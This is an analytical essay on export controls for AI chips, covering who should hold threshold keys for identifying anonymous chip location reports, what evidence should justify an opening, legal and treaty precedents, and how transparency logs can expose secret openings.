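AI chips already face distrust abroad. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips, and said American experts had described tracking and remote shutdown as mature technologies. It published no evidence of a backdoor in the H20.

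NVIDIA denied the allegation. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips did not and should not have backdoors or kill switches. He cited Clipper as a warning and distinguished controls built into hardware from optional software that the user controls. Chinese officials still discouraged companies from buying the H20. China also wants to develop its own chip industry, so it is hard to say how much the security concerns mattered.

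The episode suggests that buyers may distrust a chip because of features that lawmakers have only proposed. An opener would give nobody remote control of a chip, and its designers could publish every detail of how it works. But a chip's owner who switched the feature off would lose the ability to send valid reports, so the feature would not count as optional software in Reber's sense. NVIDIA's position may also be shifting, since it plans to make its once optional Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for some foreign cloud companies.

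Giving some of the shares to foreign organisations might help, much as Baker suggested for Clipper, but it would only address the fear that the United States could open reports alone. A buyer who suspects that the chip contains a secret means of access would still have to trust the maker or find a way to inspect the hardware.

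## Who should hold the opening keys

A foreign buyer would trust a 3-of-5 threshold only as far as it trusts the organisations that hold the keys. Each candidate has its own aims, and a government or funder can usually put pressure on it. An opening produces only a certificate, so a key holder that has sales records or location data can learn far more from it than one that has neither. The entries below are broad judgements that may not fit a particular court or company.

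| Candidate | What it wants | Who could compel or pressure it | What it already knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control agency | To catch smugglers | Its own government | Licences, trade data, intelligence |
| Chip maker | To sell chips without breaking the law | Its home government, and others where it does business | The register, its direct customers, data from its own monitoring tools |
| Certified third party | To keep its certificate and its contract | The agency that certifies it | Whatever its servers record |
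| Court | To apply the law | Higher courts, and lawmakers who change the law | What the parties file |
| Host state | Data-centre investment, control over its own territory | The exporter, by withholding chips | Customs, power and building records |
| International body | To keep its members on board | Its members, by withholding money or staff | What members report |
| Industry group | To protect its members' sales | Its members and its home government | Little itself, though its members know a lot |
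| Civil-society organisation | To defend privacy or another cause | Its funders and its home government | Almost nothing |

### Interests and pressures

The export-control agency has the strongest motive to open reports and the most information to combine them with. In the United States this would be the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) says that BIS already uses trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips and checks abroad (interviewed in Tavenner, *Should We Track AI Chips?*). Reuters reported that US authorities hid location trackers in some shipments of AI servers (cited in Crouse, 2025, *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*). Giving the agency a key share would therefore reassure few foreign buyers. The agency doesn't need a share, because it can ask the key holders to open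 a report. Someone outside the agency then has to look at each request.

The key holders depend on the chip maker's register even if the maker has no key share. The maker is also easy to compel. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that the US government sets policy and the company's responsibility is "to comply fully" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

Openings could also embarrass the chip maker, which might be reluctant to help open a report that could lead back to one of its large customers. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records senators from both parties questioning Huang on 3 December about smuggling and about sales to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. Huang conceded that smugglers are getting computers with NVIDIA chips into China, but said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting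 any.

Foreign intelligence services would also have reason to target a maker that held a share. Senators asked Huang about a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). Huang denied giving her any confidential information.

Feldgoise points out that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, so the register entry revealed by an opening often gives investigators only a starting point for tracing the chip.

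An industry group would probably side with its members. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking rules in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the Act, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for comment. If his account is right, the association would be a poor judge of whether an opening was technically justified.

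A civil-society organisation has little other information to combine with an opening, which makes its share less dangerous. The same lack of information makes it hard for the organisation to tell whether an accusation is plausible, and it would have to defend its share against intelligence services on a small budget. A court is better able to weigh evidence, but when investigators ask for a secret search, it usually hears only their side.

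An international body holding the keys might have legal immunity in the country where it sits. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states regularly create institutions to pool resources, and that these institutions tend to give members enough information to see that nobody is misusing the resources. The European Coal and Steel Community did this for industries closely tied to national security. Pooling the power to identify members' chips would be more delicate, because the members would also be the ones under suspicion.

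### A certified third party for identified chips

In CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen recommend that a trusted third party, certified by BIS, run the infrastructure for checking where chips are, to avoid conflicts of interest. This infrastructure consists of landmark servers at known locations, which time chips' replies, and reporting servers. They also want a single entity to know where each chip should be and to verify its location, even after the chip has changed hands several times. That entity could be BIS, the chip designers or a third party.

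The recommendation concerns chips that identify themselves, not opening keys. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a chip responds to a landmark server's signal with its authenticated identity. Whoever runs the servers could therefore see which chip is answering without using an opening key.

The argument about conflicts of interest applies only partly to opening keys. A third party that sells no chips has no customers to protect, but it will find it hard to refuse a request that BIS supports if it needs a certificate that BIS can withdraw. It may also profit from more checking. GeoComply, which sells location checks, argues in *The Chip Security Act* that export controls should become as technically sophisticated as the chips. A firm paid for each opening would have a similar incentive to favor more openings. A fixed fee would be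 safer, as would a certificate that BIS could not withdraw over a refusal.

### The cryptographic forensic trail

Mishra, Chevalley and colleagues (2026), in *Frontdoors, Not Backdoors*, divide the power to identify people among the police, a judge and a digital privacy group, which they call the NGO. Their design is for anonymous credentials, which let people prove facts about themselves, such as being over 18, without giving their names. Switzerland and the European Union are about to introduce national identity systems built on such credentials. But users can lend their credentials to others, for example by selling anonymous proofs of age online, and nobody can find out who did it.

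The design works as follows:

1. Whenever a user shows a credential, the user's device also encrypts the user's identity with fresh randomness. The ciphertext is the cryptographic forensic trail.
2. If the police find evidence of misuse that amounts to probable cause, they ask the judge for a search warrant.
3. If the judge grants it, the police, the judge and the NGO jointly run a protocol that decrypts only the relevant trails.

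The NGO's job is to make sure the system isn't used to track people. If the police and the judge collude, the NGO can detect the misuse and block further use, but it may not prevent the first improper decryption if the request looks proper. *Towards Accountability for Anonymous Credentials* (Mishra and Burkhart, 2026), an earlier version of the paper, allows for several NGOs.

In tests of a prototype, the trail added 13–16% to the computation a user's device does to show a credential. A one-second step would take at most 1.16 seconds, which is acceptable on a phone. Chips that used the 2004 group signature scheme wouldn't need this extra computation, because their reports would already contain such a ciphertext.

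A licensed chip could also sign reports for an unregistered one, and an opening would then identify the licensed chip. The division of roles suits chips fairly well, with export investigators in place of the police. This arrangement would be slower than a 3-of-5 threshold, however. If all three parties must take part and each is unavailable 10% of the time, 27% of justified requests fail at the first attempt.

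The NGO would have a harder job with chips than with proofs of age. Some export cases rest on intelligence that the government wouldn't show to a privacy group, so the NGO would have to approve those requests blindly or refuse them. It could still confirm that a judge had signed the warrant and count how many reports the warrant covered. Those checks would let it catch mass opening, but it could still miss an individual opening based on invented evidence.

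### All five holders in one country

The same five kinds of organisation offer very different protection depending on where they are. The comparisons below keep the earlier illustrative rates for each holder, 5% for corruption and 10% for unavailability. They also assume a 5% chance that a government compels all the holders it controls to help with an improper opening.

The first option is to give one share each to five holders in the United States: a court, the chip maker, a certified third party, an industry group and a civil-society organisation. They could agree on procedures quickly, but the US government could get every report opened with one order to three of them. The possibility of such orders raises the chance of an improper opening from 0.12% to 5.1%, which is hardly better than giving the whole key to one organisation. The government could also order three holders to refuse an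 opening, for example to protect a favoured company. A foreign state or operator could not block an opening.

Much depends on whether the holders can challenge an order. An independent court might refuse to take part and the civil-society organisation might sue, but neither action would help if a new law required all five holders to obey and keep quiet about it.

China has built a system for AI agents, programs that act on someone's behalf, that shows this limit. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes it. The Ministry of Public Security knows which person a reference number belongs to, and the State Information Center, also a government institution, knows which agent it belongs to. To identify the person behind an agent, a legal authority has to compel the State Information Center to disclose the number and then the ministry to disclose the person.

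Most of the authors work for organisations involved in the system, but they openly acknowledge that a state that compels both agencies can identify anyone, and that nothing technical prevents it from doing so in bulk. They concede that a cryptographic threshold resists abuse better, but expect that the state would in practice appoint the key holders, whose independence would therefore still depend on institutions rather than mathematics. They also warn that an authority set up to trace serious crime may gradually begin to trace minor offences. An opening key meant for smuggling cases could similarly come to be used for other purposes, perhaps in tax or labour cases.

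He and colleagues see one advantage in separate agencies, since an order to both leaves a record in each. Key shares don't guarantee even that record because, as *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* points out, someone can misuse stored decryption keys without leaving a detectable trace.

A government can't serve an order on key holders it can't find. In *PAPR*, a scheme for anonymous credentials, each user splits their identity information among a randomly chosen committee whose members stay hidden from the authority. To reach them, the authority has to post a public request. If the committees were drawn from the chips or their operators, the obvious pool, concentrated ownership could give one company too much control. For example, if a company owned 40% of the chips and each chip had an equal chance of selection, it would hold at least three seats on 32% of five-member committees.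 A pool of many unrelated organisations would work better, but each would need secure equipment and a reason to respond.

### Exporter and host state together

The second arrangement requires consent from both the exporting country and the country where the chip is supposed to be. Each side has three holders, and an opening needs two from each side.

If opening a report took both the exporter and the chip's host state, nobody would know which host to ask about an anonymous report, a problem that a single set of holders avoids. Each host would need its own joint key with the exporter, and every chip licensed for that country would have to encrypt its certificate with that key. The zero-knowledge proof would also have to show that the chip had used the right key, or a smuggler could choose a friendlier host. Anyone could then see which country a report belonged to, so the chip would be anonymous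 only among the others licensed for that country. If a small country had 300 of the 100,000 chips, one company might own them all. This design is an extrapolation, and nobody seems to have proposed it for chips.

An order from either government to all its holders would produce only half of the key. An improper opening therefore requires both governments, and would be possible about 0.3% of the time if they acted independently. They may not, and if the host went along with half of the exporter's improper orders, the figure would be at least 2.5%. The victim would probably be a company from a third country that rents a data centre in the host state, because neither government has much reason to protect it.

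Either side can block an opening by refusing. Lawmakers worry that Chinese companies get chips through intermediaries in Southeast Asia, and a host may refuse if it earns money from such a trade or would be embarrassed by its exposure. If hosts refused 30% of justified requests, 34% would fail at first, including those that failed because too few key holders were available.

The exporter can use export licences to overcome the host's refusals. A US rule of November 2026 restricts sales to some third-party data centres and requires licences for five more countries (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A government that needs licences for its next data centre can't refuse many openings. This would weaken the host's veto, though the exporter would still have to apply pressure openly enough for the host to notice.

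### Three of five across rival blocs

For the third arrangement, suppose the United States and its allies have two holders, China and its partners have two, and an international body or a neutral country has the fifth. Each bloc's leading government can give orders to both of its holders. That gets it two shares, so the neutral holder decides whether the opening goes ahead.

Either bloc could therefore abuse the key by bribing or hacking the neutral holder, or by corrupting one of the other bloc's holders. Altogether, an improper opening is possible about 1.7% of the time. A bloc could block an opening if one other holder joined its own two in refusing. The neutral holder would become the target of every dispute and would need very good security and funding that neither bloc could cut off.

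Major powers would probably reject these terms. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines a related problem, in which several states approve the rules that AI chips enforce on themselves. It predicts that each major state would demand a veto, because the others could otherwise combine against it. Smaller states could share one vote as a bloc, and the fifth share could go to such a group.

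Raising the threshold to four of five would give each bloc a veto, since the other bloc and the neutral holder together have only three shares. It would also make the neutral holder unnecessary whenever the blocs agreed. The price is deadlock. If a chip had reached China in breach of US export rules, the Chinese bloc would have little reason to help identify it, and no such opening would ever succeed. With three of five, the other three holders could still act, but all of them would have to be available. The figures compare as follows:

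| Arrangement | Improper opening possible | Justified opening fails at first |
|---|---|---|
| Five holders in one country, any three open | 5.1% | 0.9% |
| Exporter and host, host refuses three requests in ten | 0.3% | 34% |
| Rival blocs, three of five, one bloc refuses | 1.7% | 27% |
| Rival blocs, four of five, one bloc refuses | 0.3% | 100% |

If chips stop working when their rules expire, a state with a veto over updates can refuse to sign one until the others meet its demands. The 2025 analysis therefore suggests letting a majority extend the old rules. A state gains much less leverage by refusing to open a report, because the chips keep working and only the investigation stops.

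Different powers can have different thresholds. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests requiring different numbers of signatures for different kinds of update. Similarly, three holders might be enough to open one report, while releasing a tracing key might require all five. The tracing keys would then need to be encrypted under a separate key with its own shares.

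### Would rivals share a key?

There are good reasons to doubt that the United States and China would ever hold shares of one key. Harack and colleagues describe a tradeoff between transparency and security, in which a state may fear that showing it is keeping an agreement makes it less safe. An opening could reveal which company runs a rival's most important cluster. He and colleagues predict that countries with strong legal protections will honour tracing requests from countries without them only if their own safeguards apply, and that the economy of AI agents will split between these two groups. If states can't agree to trace each other's software agents, they seem unlikely to agree to trace each other's data-centre hardware.

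An exporter also has alternatives that it controls alone, such as demanding named reports, sending inspectors or hiding trackers in shipments. Giving China a say in investigations of smuggling to China would make these alternatives more attractive.

Supporters of sharing can reply that foreign buyers may reject chips if one country holds the key. Chinese officials discouraged purchases of the H20 over features that it may not have had, and foreign buyers contributed to the Clipper chip's failure. Some designers of chip controls have planned for shared authority from the start. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) proposes firmware rules set by multilateral decisions, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) says that control could lie with anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. These proposals show what designers think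 states might accept, not what any state has accepted.

Who should hold the key probably depends on the rule it would enforce. Export controls aim to keep chips from a rival. The rival gains when they fail, so sharing the key with it would be pointless, and the realistic choice is between holders in one country and a joint key with the host country. I would favour the joint key for hosts that mostly cooperate, because it gives foreign operators some protection from the exporter, and the exporter can still press a host that refuses too often. Under a treaty that limits both sides, however, each side wants to catch the other's violations and would object to a key that only the other could use.

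Even under a treaty, rival states might each hold the opening key for chips on their own territory rather than share one. The other states would check the anonymous reports and, if one showed a violation, ask the host state to open it. The host state would then reveal the chip's identity with an opening proof, perhaps only to an inspector. Nobody could identify a foreign chip without the host state's help. A state could refuse in order to hide a violation, but the others would still have the signed report and know which state had refused to explain it.

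## What evidence should be required before a chip is identified

The holders of the opening key must decide whether to grant a request while the chip is still anonymous. Nobody can undo an opening, so they need a rule for how much evidence is enough. A test's accuracy is a poor guide, because even a very accurate test can give mostly false alarms when few chips break the rules.

### Grounds for suspicion

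A report that contradicts the chip's licence, such as one marked "outside", is the most direct ground for identifying the chip. Another is a report marked "inside" that the verifier's measurements contradict. A smuggler can hide a chip's location by delaying its replies, but according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, this makes the range of possible locations suspiciously broad, and it may cover the whole globe. A slow network also widens the range, so a wide range doesn't prove tampering.

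A workload classifier is a program that estimates what a chip is doing from readings such as its power draw. If a licence allowed a chip to run AI models but not to train them, an alarm from the classifier would be another ground for identifying the chip.

A mismatch in the totals shows that a chip is missing but gives the key holders no particular report to open.

Outside intelligence usually points to a company or a building. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to map three routes by which restricted NVIDIA chips probably reach China. Evidence like this doesn't show which of a day's 2.4 million anonymous reports came from the suspect. Investigators who have a suspect would do better to ask for a one-week tracing key, or for proof that a particular chip did or did not sign a given report.

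### Measured error rates

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier that uses nine readings from a GPU, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They took the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. The runs included ordinary training, 421 runs of training disguised as something else, inference (running a trained model), cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. In 30-second samples from runs it was not trained on, the classifier caught 98.9% of the training and gave false alarms on 3.06% of the other samples.

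Rahman and Tajdari also tested 20 families of disguise by leaving each one out of the classifier's training data in turn. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that was spread over several GPUs. It did worst against attackers who had studied an earlier version of it, catching 43% to 87% depending on the disguise. The disguise that was hardest to detect hid short bursts of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small number of parameters, among long stretches of inference.

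These figures assume that the operator can't falsify the readings. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) report in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that, on current GPUs, someone who controls the host machine can reset, forge or suppress them. Instead of relying on these readings, they send the GPU computing puzzles and time its answers, which come later if it is busy with other work. They regard the results as statistical indicators, not proof.

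In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power use of an NVIDIA H200 without relying on the operator's software, by clamping a current probe around its power cables. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computation with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. In another 680 recordings of disguised training, it detected at least 99% for three of the four disguises, even when its training data excluded the disguise being tested. It detected only 48–88% for the fourth, diluted LoRA, but adding a rule based on the brief dip in power during parameter updates raised this to at least 98%.

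All of these recordings came from one GPU. An auditor also needs physical access to fit the probe, so investigators can't use it to check a chip they haven't found.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose that 100 of the 100,000 chips have been diverted to a forbidden country, and that a test flags 95% of diverted chips and 1% of the others. It would flag 95 diverted chips and 999 others. If the key holders opened one report from each flagged chip, only 8.7% of the openings would be justified.

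The calculation is simplest with odds:

odds after the test = odds before the test × (catch rate / false-alarm rate)

Before the test, the odds that a given chip is diverted are 100 to 99,900, or 1 to 999. A positive result multiplies these odds by 95, raising them to 95 to 999. A positive result on a second test with the same rates and independent errors multiplies them by 95 again, to about 9 to 1. The second test would clear all but 10 of the 999 chips that the first test wrongly flagged, but it would also miss five of the diverted chips that the first test caught.

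Two tests are rarely fully independent. Two delay measurements over the same slow network will often be wrong together. The classifier and the current probe both depend on power draw, and both did worst against diluted LoRA. Harack and colleagues recommend combining tools that make up for each other's weaknesses. The table shows how much this matters:

| Situation | Diverted chips flagged | Innocent chips flagged | Openings justified |
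|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| Second test, independent errors | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Second test repeats a tenth of the false alarms | 90 | 109 | 45% |
| Second test repeats half of the false alarms | 90 | 504 | 15% |
| One test, but 1,000 chips are diverted | 950 | 990 | 49% |

The last row matters because nobody knows how many chips are diverted. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. In the same interview, Feldgoise warns that such estimates are based on detected cases, and that it makes a big difference whether 50% or 90% of smuggling goes undetected.

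Investigators can also raise the share of openings that are justified by testing a smaller group of chips that are more likely to have been diverted. US authorities hid trackers in chip shipments they thought were at high risk of diversion, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Suppose all 100 diverted chips were among 5,000 licensed for one transit country, and each report included the country for which the chip was licensed. The same test would then flag 95 diverted chips and 49 innocent ones, so 66% of the openings would be justified.

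The odds that an alarm is correct are worse for hidden training. If 100 of the 100,000 chips were training secretly and the key holders tested each chip once, Rahman and Tajdari's rates would give 99 correct alarms and about 3,057 false ones, so only 3% would be correct. In their experiments about 97% of the alarms were correct, but 62% of the runs were training, compared with 0.1% of the chips in this example. If each chip were tested every hour and errors were independent, 53% of the chips that weren't training would set off at least one false alarm a day. A regulator can reduce false alarms by making the classifier less sensitive, but the classifier will then miss more training.

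A single alarm should lead to a second test, and only a chip that fails both should face an opening. Some people might accept an 8.7% success rate, since a wrongful opening only tells a few officials which chip sent one report, and so does far less harm than a wrongful search of a home. But running the first test every week and opening a report from every flagged chip would come too close to routine identification, because the key holders would identify about 41% of the innocent chips within a year, again assuming independent errors.

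### Standards in national law

US police need reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts and more than a hunch, to stop someone briefly. A search warrant requires the higher standard of probable cause. Under the Fourth Amendment, a warrant also requires an oath or affirmation and a particular description of what the police will search and seize (quoted in Bomboy, 2026, *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*). Courts don't define either standard as a percentage, but an 8.7% chance might amount to reasonable suspicion at most, while 90% would probably satisfy probable cause.

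The Supreme Court recently considered a similar kind of identification in *Chatrie v. United States*. In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Virginia (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy*, 2026). The police used a geofence warrant, which asks a company which phones were near a place at a certain time. In June 2026 the court held that obtaining this location data was a search. An earlier ruling had covered days or months of phone location records, but this case concerned only a few hours (UNC School of Government, *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*, 2026).

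The police therefore needed a valid warrant, but the court left lower courts to decide whether this one had probable cause and was specific enough, as Paul, Weiss explain in *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* (2026). That open question matters for chips because a request to open every report marked "outside" also starts from a place and a time instead of a suspect. However, the ruling protects a person's privacy in the location of their phone, and a company that accepted chip reports as a licence condition would have a weaker privacy claim.

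Britain requires two approvals for some surveillance warrants, an arrangement known as the double lock. The Secretary of State must personally decide to issue a bulk warrant, and a Judicial Commissioner must then approve it, as the European Court of Human Rights describes in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*. For another class of warrants, section 23 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* requires the commissioner to review the issuer's conclusions that the warrant is necessary and proportionate, applying the principles a court would use in judicial review. For chips, the head of the export agency could make the first decision and a judge the second. The proportionality test would be useful even when the evidence is strong, because the judge could ask whether an inspection or a denial proof would be enough.

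Export agencies can act on much weaker evidence. BIS can follow up an industry tip or carry out an end-use check abroad without convincing a judge. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the Senate, would make exporters report any credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, stresses that companies would keep the location data and notify the authorities only when they had such evidence.

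This would make the chip maker the first to screen the evidence, so much would depend on what counts as credible. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* warns that legitimate firms would spend time and money reporting false positives. In the example above, a maker that treated one alarm as credible evidence would report 999 innocent chips along with the 95 diverted ones.

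### Two treaties with opposite voting rules

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state can request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of all Executive Council members vote against it within 12 hours. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the Convention. Neither the requesting state nor the inspected state can vote.

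Article IV of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires at least 30 of the Council's 51 members to approve an on-site inspection (Centre for International Law, *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*). The Council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request, and the accused state has up to 72 hours to explain itself when asked.

The test-ban treaty is also stricter about evidence. A request must be based on data from the treaty's monitoring network, technical information that a state has lawfully collected by its own means, or both. During the negotiations, some states wanted to exclude the second kind because they expected the best-equipped states to use it in a discriminatory way, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*. Key holders from rival countries might well raise the same objection to American intelligence about chips.

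The difference between the voting rules is largest when many key holders stay silent. Suppose each of the five key holders independently approves a request with probability 50%, objects with probability 20% and doesn't answer with probability 30%. An opening that requires three approvals would go ahead 50% of the time, while one that goes ahead unless four key holders object would do so 99.3% of the time.

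Threshold decryption works like the test-ban rule, because a key holder who does nothing contributes no partial result. To follow the chemical weapons rule instead, the holders would have to accept a legal duty to respond, or let their machines respond automatically unless someone intervened. Automatic responses would be risky, since an intruder who could submit false requests would succeed unless someone noticed in time.

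Neither treaty offers much practical experience. No state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection, although *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) cites a count of at least 336 chemical attacks in the Syrian civil war. The test-ban treaty has not entered into force.

The test-ban rule seems the better model for chips. Inspectors looking for chemical weapons may have only hours before someone removes the evidence, so it makes sense to let inspections start by default. A signed chip report stays in the verifier's archive, so the key holders can usually take several days to decide. The chip may move in the meantime, so urgent cases need a faster route.

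### A possible procedure

The following procedure borrows from these rules. It is only a sketch, and nobody has adopted it for AI chips.

1. **Application.** The investigator lists the exact reports to open, the rule that the chip appears to have broken and the evidence. The application gives the measured error rates of each test and estimates how many of the reports come from innocent chips.
2. **Standard.** A judge approves the request only if there is probable cause for each report and an opening is proportionate. The evidence must include two grounds that are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason.
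3. **Key holders' check.** At least three key holders confirm the judge's order and the signature on each report before they respond. Any holder who refuses gives written reasons.
4. **Narrowness.** The key holders open one report for each suspected chip and send the result only to the officials named in the order. A tracing key requires a new application.
5. **Emergencies.** If a chip is likely to disappear within hours, three key holders may act before the judge has ruled. The judge reviews the case within three working days, and if the judge refuses approval, officials delete the result and can't use it as evidence.
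6. **Notice.** The chip's owner and operator receive the opening proof and a summary of the evidence within 30 days. A judge may extend this by 90 days at a time, up to a year.
7. **Appeal.** The owner or operator can challenge both the opening and the accusation before a different judge, and can have an independent expert examine the chip.
8. **Remedy.** If the accusation was wrong, the agency corrects its records, deletes the result and pays for any losses.

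Under the second step, one "outside" report would not be enough, but it probably would be if combined with a delay measurement that also placed the chip outside the licensed region. Evidence that doesn't depend on the chip's own software is especially valuable, because an operator may have modified that software.

The emergency route postpones the judge's decision but doesn't reduce the number of key holders who must take part, because the threshold stays the same unless the holders have prepared a second set of shares. The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* similarly lets officials issue a warrant in urgent cases before a commissioner has approved it. Three working days is an arbitrary figure for chips, but without a fixed deadline for the review, the emergency route could become the normal one.

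The British Act gives a right of review mainly to the official seeking a warrant. If a commissioner refuses a warrant under Part 5 of the Act, the official gets written reasons and can ask the head commissioner to decide. The owner of an identified chip needs a comparable right, but can use it only if notified of the identification. Companies that are cleared after their chips are identified should be notified too, as they have the best reason to complain. Records that let outsiders count the openings would help expose an agency that never sent notices.

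Even a successful appeal can't make officials forget what they learned from a wrongful opening. In a scheme with full anonymity, though, one opening doesn't expose the chip's other reports, so the chip can keep its signing key. If the key holders wrongly released an ordinary tracing key, the chip would have to rejoin the group with new keys.

There should also be penalties for frivolous or abusive requests. Under the test-ban treaty, a state that makes such a request may have to pay for the preparations and may temporarily lose its right to request inspections. An export agency could face similar penalties. To deal with honest errors, inspectors should record how many openings prove justified. If the agency relied on the single test described above, only about four of its first 50 openings would be justified, and the judge should then demand better evidence.

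### From the chip to the responsible party

IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* divides export checks into three kinds, which cover where a chip is, who has acquired or can access it, and what they use it for. An opened "outside" report is evidence about the chip's location but provides little evidence about the other two.

The chip's register entry identifies, at best, its first buyer, so investigators still have to find the current owner, the company that runs the machine and the customer who was using it at the time. A chip in Singapore can serve a customer in China without moving, and the data-centre operator may not know who is behind the account. If investigators need four records to get from the first buyer to the person responsible, and each is independently correct 90% of the time, all four will be correct only about 66% of the time.

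The operator isn't always to blame for hidden training. Rahman and Tajdari consider two kinds of evader, a company that hides its own training on hardware it runs and a cloud customer who deceives the operator by disguising training as permitted work. An opening would name the same chip in both cases. The operator's billing records and access logs might show which case it was, but a guilty operator could falsify them.

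Public records can help trace hidden owners. Kondi used them to map the ownership behind a chip importer with $4.6 billion in imports. But this work takes time and may still not link a company to a particular chip. A fine or the loss of a licence should therefore require both an opening and evidence about the company's own conduct.

### Chips that stay silent

Openings can't identify chips that don't report, so smugglers have a strong incentive to disconnect theirs. If 60 of the 100 diverted chips didn't report, the first test would flag only 38 diverted chips along with the 999 innocent ones, and the share of justified openings would fall from 8.7% to 3.7%. If none of the 100 reported, every opening would identify an innocent chip.

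A monthly roll call could show which chips were missing. Each chip would use its long-term key to sign a named statement that it still existed, without giving its location or activity. Someone with a copy of the key could sign for a missing chip, so the key would have to stay inside the hardware. The roll call would reveal how many working chips each customer had, but the maker already knows much of this from its sales records. This is an extrapolation, not a published design.

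Many of the chips that missed a roll call would not have been diverted. If 1% of the undiverted chips were broken, in storage or switched off for a refit, about 999 of them would miss it along with the 100 diverted ones, which is the base-rate problem again. But the agency could ask each owner to reconnect the chip or show it to an inspector, without opening any reports. That should clear most of the honest owners fairly cheaply. CSET recommends physical inspections for following up such leads. Inspecting every chip would be much less practical. According to Tavenner, the centre's researchers simulated more than ten million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing the chips' replies. Timing works only on chips that reply.

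## Public records that expose secret openings

The procedure sketched above does not stop key holders from ignoring it. Three of the five could meet in private, apply their shares to an archived report and learn which chip sent it, without changing the report, the chip or the public key. This misuse of a decryption key leaves no evidence, and Bruschi, Esposito and colleagues call it "invisible access" in *Deflating Mass-Surveillance Attempts in the Post-Snowden Era*. *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* points out that misuse of a stolen signing key is easier to discover, because it can leave forged certificates that investigators find on the internet.

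A public record of requests exposes only people who file a request. Several designs try to close this gap by making publication a condition of opening.

### How a transparency log works

A transparency log is a public list that its operator can add to but can't secretly alter. Web browsers rely on such logs to expose wrongly issued website certificates.

Suppose a log has eight entries. The operator hashes each one to get h1 to h8, and then combines the hashes in pairs:

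- h1 and h2 give h12, and the other pairs give h34, h56 and h78.
- h12 and h34 give h1234, and h56 and h78 give h5678.
- h1234 and h5678 give the root.

The operator signs the root and publishes it. The root is only 32 bytes long, but changing any entry would change it.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. For entry 6, the operator sends h5, h78 and h1234. A key holder hashes the entry to get h6, then combines it with h5 to get h56, with h78 to get h5678, and with h1234 to get a root. If this matches the published root, the entry is in the log. A log with a million entries needs only 20 hashes per proof, or 640 bytes.

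A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries. Suppose the log had six entries last week, so its root was the hash of h1234 and h56. The operator now sends h1234, h56 and h78. An auditor checks that the first two give last week's root and that all three give today's. If the operator had rewritten entry 3, h1234 would be different and the first two hashes would no longer give last week's root.

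A dishonest operator could still keep two logs, showing one to the key holders and the other to the public. Each would pass both tests, so people must either compare the roots they receive or have independent witnesses sign every root. *On the Trustworthiness of Trusted Third Parties* (Brorsson, 2025) argues that current tools for logs of people's public keys are insecure because they provide only weak consistency, and proposes a stronger technique.

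By itself, a log proves that an entry existed by a certain time and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the entry is true or that every opening has an entry.

The log is much more useful if each key holder refuses to respond to a request without an inclusion proof for it. One honest holder among the three who take part is then enough to force the request to be published.

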